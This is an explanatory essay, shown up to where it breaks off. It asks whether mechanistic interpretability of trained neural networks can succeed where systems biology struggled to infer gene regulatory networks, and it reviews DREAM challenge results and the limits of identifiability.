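# Can mechanistic interpretability succeed where systems biology struggled to reverse-engineer regulatory networks?

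## Gene networks, trained networks and the argument from precedent

Systems biology studies how the parts of a cell or organism work together, and one of its largest projects has been to find out which genes control which others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field within artificial intelligence, try to explain what a trained neural network does by identifying its internal parts and the connections between them. Both fields try to reverse-engineer working systems that nobody designed in detail. Systems biologists have been doing this since about 2000, and the question is whether their record predicts how well mechanistic interpretability will do.

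### How genes regulate one another

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can read. The cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA, a step called transcription, and then builds a protein from the copy. Liver cells and brain cells carry nearly the same genes and differ mostly in which ones they read, and how much. Proteins called transcription factors control much of this by binding DNA and changing how strongly the cell reads particular genes. Transcription factors that raise a gene's output are called activators, and those that lower it are called repressors.

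*Modeling transcriptional regulatory networks* (Bolouri and Davidson, 2002) reduces transcriptional regulation to a few equations. Activator molecules keep binding to their site and falling off. Once the two rates balance, an activator at concentration U occupies the site for a fraction Y = U / (U + K) of the time, where K is the concentration at which the site is occupied half the time. Raising U from K to 9K only raises Y from one half to nine tenths, so further increases in concentration matter less. The gene's protein settles at a level proportional to Y. If a gene needs two activators at once, its output is proportional to Y₁Y₂, a soft version of the logical AND. If either activator is enough, the output is proportional to Y₁ + Y₂ − Y₁Y₂, a soft OR. With each site occupied half the time, the AND gene runs at a quarter of its maximum and the OR gene at three quarters. If the activators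 also help each other to bind, the response steepens until the gene behaves almost like a switch.

A gene regulatory network is the set of influences by which the products of some genes raise or lower the activity of others. Each directed influence, from a transcription factor to a gene it regulates, is an edge. The edges connect because the regulated gene may itself make a transcription factor. Knowing the edges is not enough to determine the network's behaviour. Bolouri and Davidson give the example of a gene whose protein represses the gene itself. Its output may hold steady or oscillate, depending on the rates involved.

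### How a trained network computes

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and replaces any negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron can excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one. Neurons can perform the same logic as genes. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, with both weights equal to 1. If its bias b is −1.5, it becomes active only when both inputs are on (AND), and if b is −0.5, either one is enough (OR). In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixels and the last gives a score for each possible label.

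Language models also use an operation called attention. The model splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each. At an attention layer, it computes a "query" from the current token's numbers and a "key" from the numbers of each token up to and including the current one. It multiplies the query by each key to get a match score, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses these to mix information from the matching tokens into the current one. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The weights that produce the queries and keys stay fixed, but how strongly one token influences another changes with every sentence.

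A network's weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program runs the network on examples, measures its error (for a language model, how little probability it gave to the token that came next), and calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η sets the step size. This method is called gradient descent, and training a large model takes a great many such steps. No one decides what a particular neuron is for. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

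### What the two fields promised

Kitano (2002), in *Systems Biology*, wanted the older field to explain a living system's structure, including its network of gene interactions, and how the system behaves over time. He also wanted methods for controlling living systems and principles for designing or modifying them. He saw a wiring diagram as only a first step, comparing it to a road map when biologists want to understand the traffic. He hoped that once biologists understood enough regulatory circuits, they might arrange them in a kind of "periodic table".

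In the same year, Lazebnik (2002) criticised biologists' approach in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*. He worked on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. About 10,000 papers a year were being published on it, and he felt that understanding shrank as the facts piled up. To find the flaw, he imagined biologists trying to understand a broken transistor radio, which has about a hundred components and which engineers already understand. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. Removing one wire stops the music because it is the only link between the antenna and the rest of the radio, so the biologists name the antenna the Most Important Component. A graduate student then finds another part that is just as vital in radios that don't need the antenna. Supporters of each part argue until somebody discovers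 a switch that selects between the two parts.

Eventually these biologists have catalogued every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part. They can then mend a radio that has a burnt component, but they will probably fail with one whose adjustable components are out of tune, because that fault doesn't show in how the parts look or connect. A trained repairman could fix it, and Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. Engineers' diagrams follow fixed rules and include quantities, so any engineer can read one and calculate from it, whereas biologists drew a favourite protein in the middle with arrows to everything else. He rejected the excuse that cells are too complex for the engineers' approach, since he considered complexity a term "inversely related to the degree of understanding".

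Interpretability got its own programme with Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. They made three claims, which they called speculative, on the model of three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839 (the last of Schwann's was badly wrong):

- Features are the fundamental units of a neural network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and sometimes to a single neuron.
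- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. This is the claim of universality.

Olah and colleagues' best case came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which certain neurons respond to curved edges at a particular angle. The weights feeding these neurons from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer were themselves arranged in a curve. The researchers could write weights by hand to implement the same method, and the result behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence for one small circuit. They had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality, a couple of simple features that appeared in several vision models. They took the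 idea of recurring circuit patterns from systems biology, and they too imagined a "periodic table", in their case of visual features.

Lazebnik's complaint has a counterpart in interpretability. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". They are still better off than his biologists in one respect, because the weights already describe a trained network exactly and in numbers. Researchers still lack a description at a level a person could use.

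### Four standards of success

Either field could succeed in one sense and fail in another, so it helps to distinguish four standards of success. An intervention here means setting or removing a part from outside, as opposed to watching it vary.

| Standard | In a gene regulatory network | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| A correct list of edges | Which transcription factors act on which genes | Which internal parts act on which others when the network produces a given behaviour |
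| Prediction of interventions | How other genes respond when an experimenter disables one | How the output shifts when a researcher removes or alters a part |
| An explanation a person can follow | Why the cell responds as it does, in terms a biologist can reason with | What method the network uses, in terms a researcher can reason with |
| The ability to change behaviour as intended | Turning one type of cell into another, or correcting a disease | Removing a harmful ability and leaving the others intact |

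The self-repressing gene shows that a complete list of edges may not be enough to predict a network's behaviour. Interventions can also succeed without an explanation that anyone could follow. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (Mellis and Raj, 2015) describes CellNet, a program that infers regulatory networks from measurements of gene activity. CellNet proposed interventions to improve the conversion of B cells into macrophages, another type of immune cell. The interventions worked as predicted, but they didn't provide a simple explanation of cell identity. Mellis and Raj took this as a sign that a cell's fate depends on a great many quantities at once.

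Researchers in both fields have mostly aimed for prediction and control. The Kitano Symbiotic Systems Project (2004) called Kitano's four aims "key milestones to judge how much we understand the system", and none of the four requires a result simple enough for a person to grasp as a whole. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Yet the circuits in *Zoom In* drew attention because a person could read them. If people can't read whole models this way, interpretability might still make prediction and control possible, perhaps with software doing much of the reading.

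### The argument from precedent

A sceptic who wants to use the record of systems biology against interpretability has to establish four things:

1. Systems biology fell short of its aim for whole regulatory networks.
2. The cause lay in properties of the networks, and not only in poor data.
3. Trained networks share those properties.
4. Circuit-level explanation will therefore not scale to whole models.

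Mellis and Raj's account of systems biology's shortfall is useful because they worked in the field and liked it. They list successes with small systems, such as the feedback that bacteria use to adjust how often they tumble as they swim. Researchers had planned to combine models of such systems into a model of the whole cell. In 2015, Mellis and Raj judged that existing models for animals were "still largely useless" as building blocks for this. They were more hopeful about bacteria, for which early whole-cell simulations looked promising.

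Blaming the networks themselves is harder to justify. Lazebnik blamed the biologists, and if he was right, a better formal language would have fixed the problem. Mellis and Raj, however, think that messiness is a basic feature of biological regulation. In one of their examples, biologists thought the gene *elt-2* was the master regulator of the gut in the worm *C. elegans*, but worms without it still grew something close to a gut. Removing *elt-7* as well did far more damage, but some well-formed gut cells still appeared. Such redundancy, where several parts can each do the same job, is a property of the worm, so better instruments would only show it more clearly.

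Their other main example is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reprogrammable chip in the 1990s. He started from random configurations of 100 cells and selected for the ability to tell two tones apart. After about 4,100 generations the circuit did this very well, but standard design principles could not explain how. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Five of the cells that mattered had no ordinary connection to the rest of the circuit, and one of the five had a very large effect. When he moved the circuit to another part of the chip, it worked less well. The circuit apparently relied on physical properties of the silicon that engineers ignore.

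This vivid result comes from one device, and its strangest part cannot recur in a trained network, where the computation is arithmetic and a neuron with no chain of weights leading to the output has no effect on it. But a trained network could still perform well without being built from functional modules, meaning groups of parts whose job can be described with little reference to the rest. Even in cells, the absence of such modules is disputed. Bolouri and Davidson expected regulatory networks to divide into modules as engineered systems do. Mellis and Raj also cite Rob Phillips, who holds that many subjects look messy until decades of careful work bring order to them, and whose group explained gene regulation in *E. coli* bacteria through a single principle. Mellis and Raj leave open whether that success will extend to animals.

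Evolution shapes gene networks and gradient descent shapes trained networks, and neither process rewards a system for being easy to understand. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), add that both kinds of network are complex systems of the sort that resists reduction to simple mechanisms. Some difficulties may come with inferring mechanisms in any complicated network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compared interpretability with neuroscience and found recurring bottlenecks of this kind. But trained networks are far more accessible than cells. A researcher can record every activation in a trained network, rerun an input with identical results, and alter any weight at will, which no biologist can do with a cell.

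The argument therefore works only if trained networks share whatever held systems biology back. Noisy RNA measurements would explain much of the failure in biology but give no reason to expect the same failure with a language model. Redundancy could trouble both fields, because removing one of two interchangeable parts misleads the experimenter however good the measurements are.

### The opposite inference

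Wentworth (2019), in *Book Review*, drew a hopeful conclusion from systems biology. He had once argued that there was no reason to expect human-understandable structure in organisms, deep neural networks or anything else that nobody designed to be understood. Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* did much to change his mind. Alon argues that random evolutionary changes repeatedly produce the same small set of circuit elements. In *E. coli*, about 300 transcription factors regulate some 4,500 protein-coding genes, and a few wiring patterns, called network motifs, occur far more often than expected by chance.

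Wentworth's explanation is that cells have to work reliably in noisy conditions, and few designs can. Suppose a cell must sense a chemical outside it, but the number of its receptors, R, varies by chance. In a simple design, 20% more receptors would give a reading 20% too strong. Cells avoid this with receptors that switch an internal signal molecule both on and off. This looks wasteful, but it has a purpose, and a short calculation shows why it works. Suppose each receptor switches molecules on at rate a and off at rate b, both of which depend on how much of the chemical is outside, and let x be the fraction of molecules that are on. Then x settles when aR(1 − x) = bRx. R cancels, leaving x = a / (a + b), so the reading does not depend on the number of receptors.

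This evidence is biased because a textbook selects mechanisms that somebody has understood, and there could be many that nobody has. The examples themselves may also be biased, because a published regulatory network contains only the edges that biologists have detected, and feedback loops and other tangled connections are harder to detect than simple ones. The published network can then look simpler than the one in the cell. The frequency of motifs is mainly evidence that the wiring is not random, which does not show that people can understand it.

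The objection weakens the inference but does not defeat it. Any unfinished science has systems that nobody understands yet, and this is poor evidence that those systems are opaque unless capable people have tried hard to understand them. One of Wentworth's examples is also less affected by the selection. To learn how embryos could lay down body patterns reliably, a research group searched by brute force through the possible settings of a chemical model. Only a few tiny regions of the parameter space worked, and all of them used much the same mechanism. The search did not favour settings that humans would find easy to follow, although humans had chosen the model.

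Even so, these systems have only a handful of parts. Alon's circuits could all be as intelligible as he describes even if no one can explain the network that contains them, in which case Wentworth and the sceptic would both be right about biology. To avoid the selection, researchers would have to choose a whole network before knowing whether it can be analysed, and then measure how much of it the available methods recover.

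## How much wiring the DREAM challenges recovered

The sceptic's argument starts from the claim that systems biology fell short of recovering whole regulatory networks. The DREAM challenges (Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods), a series of public competitions, measured the size of that shortfall. They tested network inference, which means estimating a network's edges from measurements of its parts, usually the amount of messenger RNA that a cell makes from each gene. Researchers were publishing new inference methods at a rate that doubled every two years, and they mostly tested their own methods, whereas DREAM had other people score them.

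### How a blind challenge works

A fair test needs a network whose edges only the organisers know. Marbach, Prill and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference* that contestants would recognise a well-known network, and that nobody can mark answers about an unknown one. The organisers could simulate a network on a computer, so that they knew every edge because they had put it there. Or they could take real measurements from a well-studied organism and hide its identity and the names of its genes, so that nobody could look up the answers.

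Prill and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, acknowledged that simulated data are less realistic but come from a network whose wiring is known. They also reported a more basic objection from an earlier DREAM conference, that researchers should predict only what can be measured, and that a biological network is itself a kind of model. They saw merit in the objection but kept the network challenges because so many biologists were still trying to infer networks.

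Each team returned a list of possible edges, ranked from most to least confident. The organisers compared it with a gold standard, the set of edges they took as true. At any point in the list, two quantities describe how well it has done so far:

precision = true edges so far / pairs listed so far

recall = true edges so far / all true edges in the gold standard

One DREAM3 entry had seven true edges among its first ten pairs, so its precision over those ten was 0.7. As more of a list is counted, recall can only rise, while precision usually falls. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the whole list in one number. Suppose a list has five pairs, and the two true edges come first and fourth. Precision is 1 when recall reaches 1/2 and 2/4 when recall reaches 1, so the area is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. A list that ranks all the true edges above the other pairs scores 1, and a long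 list in random order scores about the fraction of its pairs that are true edges.

Accuracy, the share of pairs classified correctly, would be useless here because edges are so rare. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, used the simulated network from DREAM5, which has 4,012 true edges and 274,380 pairs without one. A program that predicted no edges would classify about 98.6% of the pairs correctly without finding any of the true edges. On precision and recall, a random list for this network scores about 0.014.

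DREAM also reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false pair. Guessing gives 0.5. When edges are rare, the AUROC can be high even if most top-ranked pairs are false. If all 4,012 edges were scattered through the top tenth of the list, for example, it would be about 0.96, though only one in seven pairs there would be a true edge.

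Small differences between methods on either score deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues found that popular programs draw the precision-recall curve differently. One DREAM5 entry ranked second of 29 with one program and twenty-fifth with another.

### Simulated networks in DREAM3 and DREAM4

DREAM3, held in 2008, used simulated networks of 10, 50 and 100 genes, five of each size. Marbach and colleagues took the wiring from pieces of known *E. coli* and yeast networks and added equations for how fast each gene makes messenger RNA and protein. The 29 teams received better data than biologists usually have: messenger RNA levels in the undisturbed network, levels after disabling each gene in turn or halving its maximum output, and time series of the network recovering from disturbances. They did not receive protein levels. A 100-gene network has 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible edges, not counting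 genes that regulate themselves.

The same team won at all three network sizes. On the 100-gene networks, a random list would match any of the top four entries less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. Even so, most methods had a precision below one half, and 11 of the 29 did no better than guessing on average. Inexperience may explain some of the poor results, but well-known specialists placed at every level of the ranking.

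Marbach and colleagues then looked at which edges the methods got wrong, and found three recurring errors:

- When one transcription factor regulates two genes, the activity of the two genes rises and falls together. Methods tended to draw a false edge between them.
- In a cascade, A regulates B and B regulates C. Methods tended to add a false shortcut from A to C.
- When several transcription factors regulate the same gene, methods ranked the true edges too low.

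The third error affected some methods much more than others. When a gene had only one regulator, the fourth-placed method ranked that edge at the 97th percentile of its list in the median case. When a gene had nine regulators, the median fell to the 46th percentile, no better than a random ordering. Only the winning method still ranked edges well for genes with many regulators.

Bolouri and Davidson's soft OR gate helps to explain this. Suppose a transcription factor occupies its site half the time and nothing else regulates the gene. Disabling it takes the gene's output from 0.5 to zero, which is easy to see. If a second transcription factor also regulates the gene and occupies its own site 90% of the time, the output starts at 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Disabling the first factor then lowers the output only to 0.9, a change that noise can easily hide. This redundancy within a single gene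 makes a real edge hard to detect even in an experiment that tests it directly.

The winning method used possibly the simplest model of all the entries and got most of its score from the data on disabled genes. Its strength on genes with many regulators came with a weakness. It could not distinguish direct from indirect regulation, so it drew more false direct links between indirectly connected genes than other methods did. Marbach and colleagues expected all these errors to be worse in real cells, which have layers of control that the simulation left out.

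DREAM4 followed in 2009. According to GNW's *DREAM network inference challenge*, a page from the makers of the simulation software, 33 teams submitted 300 networks. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* describes a design much like the previous year's, with simulated networks of 10 and 100 genes. Under DREAM's instructions, teams had to give the direction of each edge but not whether it raised or lowered the target's activity. In a bonus round, they could also predict the effect of disabling two genes at once. The main scores therefore measured only the first of the four standards of success, a correct list of edges, and left the second, predicting interventions, to the bonus round.

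One version of the DREAM4 task gave teams 100 measurements of 100 genes, with many genes disturbed at a time. *TIGRESS* (Haury, Mordelet and colleagues, 2012) reports that the winning method, GENIE3, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.154 to 0.231 across the five networks. The networks had between 176 and 249 true edges out of 9,900 pairs, so random lists would have scored around 0.02. GENIE3 scored six to twelve times better than chance but far below a perfect score of 1.

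### DREAM5 and real organisms

In 2010 DREAM5 moved to four networks, each the size of a whole genome. Three came from real organisms: *E. coli*, which has the best-known regulatory network of any free-living organism; baker's yeast, which is single-celled but has cells built like those of animals and plants; and *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes infections in people. The fourth was a simulation modelled on the known wiring of *E. coli*. The measurements came from microarrays, chips that record the messenger RNA of thousands of genes at once.

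| Network | Possible regulators | Genes | Microarrays | Conditions | Edges in gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 195 | 1,643 | 805 | 487 | 4,012 |
| *E. coli* | 296 | 4,297 | 805 | 487 | 2,066 |
| Yeast | 183 | 5,667 | 536 | 321 | 3,940 |
| *S. aureus* | 90 | 2,677 | 160 | 53 | too few known to score |

Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, compared 35 methods, 29 from contestants and six existing tools. Teams knew which genes might be transcription factors, but not which organism they were studying. For *E. coli*, the gold standard contained only edges with strong experimental evidence. For yeast, it contained edges where a transcription factor binds near the gene and evolution has preserved the binding site.

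Haury and colleagues, whose TIGRESS method came third overall, give scores for the top three entries and for two widely used older tools, CLR and ARACNE. Each cell below lists the area under the precision-recall curve, then the AUROC.

| Method | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.291 / 0.815 | 0.093 / 0.617 | 0.021 / 0.518 |
| ANOVerence | 0.245 / 0.780 | 0.119 / 0.671 | 0.022 / 0.519 |
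| TIGRESS | 0.301 / 0.782 | 0.069 / 0.595 | 0.020 / 0.517 |
| CLR | 0.255 / 0.773 | 0.075 / 0.590 | 0.021 / 0.516 |
| ARACNE | 0.187 / 0.763 | 0.069 / 0.572 | 0.018 / 0.504 |
| Random guessing | 0.014 / 0.5 | roughly 0.01 / 0.5 | roughly 0.02 / 0.5 |

The chance levels for the two real organisms are estimates. The simulation copied *E. coli*'s wiring, so edges should be about as rare in both and the chance levels similar. The yeast estimate is based on ARACNE's score of 0.018, which was statistically no better than a random list's.

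On the simulated network, the best of these methods did about twenty times better than chance. On *E. coli*, ANOVerence did perhaps nine times better than chance, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.119, which means that true edges soon became scarce further down its list. On yeast, the methods barely beat chance.

Marbach and colleagues attribute the poor results in yeast partly to the methods' shared assumption that a transcription factor's messenger RNA rises and falls with that of its targets. This relationship held in *E. coli* but not in yeast, probably because yeast cells do more regulation after transcription. A cell can change a protein's amount or activity without changing its messenger RNA. The yeast gold standard was also less complete, which would lower the scores of even a good method. Neither explanation implies that yeast lacks regulatory wiring, but the first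 suggests that messenger RNA alone is a poor guide to it.

No type of method was best on every network. GENIE3 and ANOVerence led on *E. coli*, two regression methods led on the simulated network, and two methods that each combined several techniques led on yeast. The details of a method mattered more than its general approach. Several teams used the same form of regression, but their results varied widely depending on how they resampled the data.

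### Cascades and feed-forward loops

For some pairs of errors, avoiding one meant making the other. In a feed-forward loop, A regulates B, and both A and B regulate C. A cascade differs only in lacking the direct edge from A to C. In both patterns, A's activity rises and falls with C's.

In a cascade, gene A regulates B and B regulates C. In a feed-forward loop, A also regulates C directly. Methods based on correlation or mutual information, a more general measure of dependence, tend to draw an edge wherever two genes vary together, so they did well on feed-forward loops but added false edges from A to C in cascades. Regression methods look for a small set of transcription factors that each improve the prediction of C beyond what the others provide. Once B is in the set, A adds little and is left out, so these methods correctly omit the edge from A to C in cascades but miss it in feed-forward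 loops.

Experiments that disable a transcription factor helped identify its targets and the direction of edges. Methods that explicitly used these experiments recovered the targets much more reliably. But when A regulates B and B regulates C, disabling A also changes C, and the same methods drew more false direct edges from A to C. The data also contained few such experiments. Only 67 of the *E. coli* microarrays involved interventions on a particular transcription factor, as did three for yeast and none for *S. aureus*.

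### Pooled predictions

Different methods made different mistakes, so Marbach and colleagues tried combining the teams' ranked lists. They averaged each possible edge's rank across all the lists and sorted the edges by that average. The pooled list had a higher overall score than any of the 35 methods. It came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast.

Pooling as few as five randomly chosen methods gave better results, on average, than using a single method. With 20 methods, the pooled list ranked first or second against the individual methods 98% of the time. Three methods of different types did better together than three of the same type. Pooling still worked when up to about a fifth of the lists were bad, because their errors were mostly noise. Similarly, in DREAM3, the pooled list from all 29 teams came second on the ten-gene networks.

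Pooling the methods mainly protects against choosing a poor one. On each real organism, at least two single methods beat the pooled prediction, but a biologist studying a new organism can't know in advance which ones will. Averaging also can't correct mistakes that most methods make, such as missing the edges in yeast that leave no trace in messenger RNA.

### From 1.27 million candidates to 1,688 edges

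The pooled network for *E. coli* shows most clearly what these methods could recover. With 296 possible regulators and 4,297 genes, there are about 1.27 million candidate edges. The pooled network keeps the top 1,688, or about one in 750, and Marbach and colleagues estimated its precision at 50%. Random pairs would have a precision of one or two per cent.

The scoring ignored predictions about genes outside the gold standard, so precision can be estimated only for pairs of genes within it. Any predicted edge missing from the gold standard counted as an error, but some of these may be real edges that nobody had found yet, so the true precision could be higher than 50%. It could also be lower for less-studied genes.

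Recall was much worse. *Knowledge of the perturbation design is essential for accurate gene regulatory network inference* (Seçilmiş, Hillerton and colleagues, 2022) reports that no method in the challenge had an area under the precision-recall curve above 0.15 on *E. coli*, and the pooled list was not the best there. If the list's precision stayed at 50% or more down to the cut-off, its recall at that point was at most 0.3, because 0.5 × 0.3 already gives an area of 0.15. It would then have recovered at most about 620 of the 2,066 known edges. The network of known edges also includes only 1,505 of the 4,297 genes, so nearly two thirds of the genes have no edges in it.

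Marbach and colleagues also tested 53 of the pooled network's new predictions in the laboratory, each linking one of five transcription factors to a target gene. They activated each transcription factor with a chemical, such as copper sulfate for *cueR*, and measured the target gene's response in normal bacteria and in bacteria without the transcription factor. A prediction had support if the gene responded only in the normal bacteria. Of the 53 predictions, 23 (43%) had support, close to the estimate of 50%.

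Accuracy varied widely between transcription factors. Ten of 12 predictions were right for *purR*, which controls the production of some DNA building blocks, but none were right for *rhaR*, which controls the digestion of the sugar rhamnose. This is probably because cells adjusted their production of DNA building blocks in many of the 487 conditions, while none of the conditions tested rhamnose. However, four of seven predictions for *cueR* were right, even though no condition tested copper, the metal it responds to.

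This was a serious test, because the data contained no experiments that disabled any of the five transcription factors. It was also favourable, because the five were chosen from those with at least eight new predictions in the most reliable part of the list. A positive result shows that the target's response depends on the transcription factor, but proving that the factor binds near the target would take a different experiment.

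For *S. aureus*, biologists knew too few edges to estimate precision. But in the pooled network, one densely connected module of 27 genes contained seven with known links to disease, including several toxin genes. The other 20 had no known function, and their connections suggest that they may also help the bacterium cause disease.

### Signalling in cancer cells

*Inferring causal molecular networks* (Hill, Heiser and colleagues, 2016) describes HPN-DREAM, a later challenge that used human cells and scored the answers with an intervention. It concerned signalling networks rather than gene regulatory networks. In signalling networks, proteins alter one another, often by attaching phosphate groups, and pass on messages within minutes. An edge meant that inhibiting one protein could change the amount of another.

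The organisers exposed four breast cancer cell lines to eight stimuli each, which made 32 contexts. For each context, teams received measurements over time of about 45 proteins, in untreated cells and in cells treated with drugs that block particular proteins. The organisers held back the results for one more drug, which blocks the protein mTOR. They then traced the edges leading out from mTOR in each submitted network and checked whether the proteins those edges reached were the ones that had changed under the drug. This let them score a network without knowing the true edges.

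The best team had a mean AUROC of 0.78 across the 32 contexts, and a pool of all the entries reached 0.80. Much of this accuracy came from known biology, because teams could see the proteins' names and use published databases. The second-placed entry built its network entirely from earlier knowledge, without using the new measurements. When Hill and colleagues pooled several such networks, the combined network scored 0.79, almost the same as the pool of all the entries. The best team that used no earlier knowledge scored 0.71.

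Hill and colleagues concluded that causal network inference "may be feasible" in complex mammalian cells, and by "feasible" they meant performing significantly better than chance. Eight of the 80 teams met that standard in at least half of the contexts. The test was also easier than recovering a wiring diagram. It used one drug and did not distinguish direct from indirect effects, so a network that reached the right proteins by the wrong routes would have scored just as well.

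A companion task asked teams to predict how protein levels would change over time under drugs they hadn't seen. Two of the three highest-ranked entries simply averaged the training data. Hill and colleagues attribute this partly to a flaw in the scoring, so the result is weak evidence that modelling was pointless. But the challenge still gave little evidence that models could predict the effects of interventions in real cells.

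### Above chance, but far from a wiring diagram

"Struggled" is fair if it refers only to the DREAM teams' task, which was to infer networks by computer, mostly from messenger RNA data and without knowing the genes' identities. Biologists had already found the 2,066 edges in the *E. coli* gold standard through slower experiments, so the low scores do not mean that regulatory edges are impossible to discover.

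The inferred networks were also more informative than a count of correct edges suggests. Haury and colleagues found that, on another set of *E. coli* data, TIGRESS's false edges joined genes two steps apart in the known network much more often than chance would predict. Most of these pairs shared a regulator, so even a false edge could lead a biologist to related genes. Pooled lists also gave some idea of which transcription factors have many targets. *ComHub* found that the number of targets predicted for each factor had a correlation of 0.71 with the number in the gold standard in the simulated network, but only 0.38 in *E. coli*.

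In another DREAM challenge, teams received a model of a small network with three links missing and could buy simulated experiments to help find them. *Network topology and parameter estimation* reports that no team found more than one. Teams did better in a related task where they only had to estimate the rates in a network. They predicted the behaviour of three proteins well, even under conditions they hadn't seen.

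Better algorithms have not closed the gap. *KBoost* compares six methods published between 2010 and 2020 on the DREAM5 data. The best score on the simulated network was 0.44, well above anything in the table of DREAM5 scores. The six methods scored between 0.04 and 0.10 on *E. coli*, and all scored 0.02 on yeast. The newer methods also had an advantage, because the gold standards were public by then and designers could have tuned their methods to match them.

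Changing the data made a larger difference. Seçilmiş and colleagues selected the *E. coli* experiments in which researchers had disabled or boosted a known gene, then ran methods that use the identity of that gene. These methods scored between 0.30 and 0.38, while methods without that information scored at most 0.03 on the same experiments. The comparison covers only a small part of the network, so it doesn't show that whole-genome inference would work as well. But it suggests that much of the difficulty with *E. coli* came from what the experiments had measured, and not only from the network.

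## Why the data did not determine the wiring

Inference methods did far better on *E. coli* when they used information about which gene each experiment had disabled, so part of the problem was the data. More measurements would have helped if the only problem was noise, but even perfect measurements of the same kind would not have determined the wiring if many different networks were compatible with them. A network is identifiable if no other network fits the data equally well. In *Assessment of Network Inference Methods*, Siegenthaler and Gunawan (2014) stress that identifiability depends on the data and not on the method, so no algorithm can recover wiring that the data leave open.

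The wiring was hard to identify from the DREAM5 data because there were too few conditions, some transcription factors' activities rose and fell together, and some causes were not measured. Incomplete gold standards were a separate problem that affected the scores but not the inferred networks.

### Too few conditions

Many inference methods treat a gene's activity, g, as a weighted sum of the activities of the possible transcription factors:

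g = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …

A weight of zero means there is no edge. Each condition supplies one equation, and the weights are the unknowns. Suppose a gene has two possible regulators and the only condition gives t₁ = 1, t₂ = 2 and g = 4. The weights (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1) all fit exactly, though they imply different wiring.

The *S. aureus* data had 90 possible regulators and 53 conditions. With 90 unknowns and at most 53 independent equations, any gene that has one exact fit has infinitely many. If the 53 equations are independent, every gene has an exact fit, even if its measurements are replaced with random numbers, so a perfect fit is no evidence for an edge. The 160 microarrays do not change this, because repeating a condition averages out noise without adding an equation.

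Methods compensate for the shortage by assuming that each gene has few regulators. According to Marbach and colleagues, TIGRESS selects five transcription factors per gene in each of many resampled versions of the data. There are about 44 million ways to choose five factors from 90, and 53 conditions can often identify the right set if there is little noise. But the inferred network then depends on the assumption as well as the data.

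A shortage of conditions can't be the main problem for the other two organisms. *E. coli* had 487 conditions for 296 possible regulators and yeast had 321 for 183, so both had more equations than unknowns. The methods did much worse on yeast, even though it had slightly more conditions per regulator. These counts somewhat overstate the amount of independent data. *On the Choice and Number of Microarrays for Transcriptional Regulatory Network Inference* (Cosgrove, Gardner and Kolaczyk, 2010) found that the microarrays in a large *E. coli* collection were far from independent of one another.

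### Regulators that vary together

Extra conditions help only if the regulators vary separately. If transcription factors A and B always have the same activity, then g = 2A, g = 2B and g = A + B fit a target gene's expression g equally well, and more conditions of the same kind would not separate them. If A and B have a correlation r below 1, more conditions do help, but the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if A and B were uncorrelated. At r = 0.9, a researcher needs about five times as many conditions for the same precision, and at r = 0.99 about fifty times as many.

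Fang, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Global transcriptional regulatory network for Escherichia coli robustly connects gene expression*, assembled a network of 3,797 well-supported edges. They then trained models to predict the activity of 1,364 transcription units, which are stretches of DNA that the cell reads as one piece, from the messenger RNA levels of each unit's known regulators. For 86% of the units, these models predicted activity significantly better than models trained on shuffled data.

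Fang and colleagues then replaced the known regulators with randomly chosen transcription factors, leaving out any that closely tracked the real ones. The real regulators gave significantly better predictions for only 14% of the units. So many transcription factors vary together that the wrong ones usually predict a gene about as well as the right ones. Accurate predictions of gene activity are therefore weak evidence that a model has the right edges.

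### Three genes and three explanations

The direction of an edge can also remain open. Suppose that, over a great many conditions, genes X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, Y and Z have 0.5, and X and Z have 0.4. If each gene's activity is measured in standard deviations from its average, three networks with two edges each explain these numbers:

- **X regulates Y, and Y regulates Z.** Y = 0.8X + noise, and Z = 0.5Y + noise.
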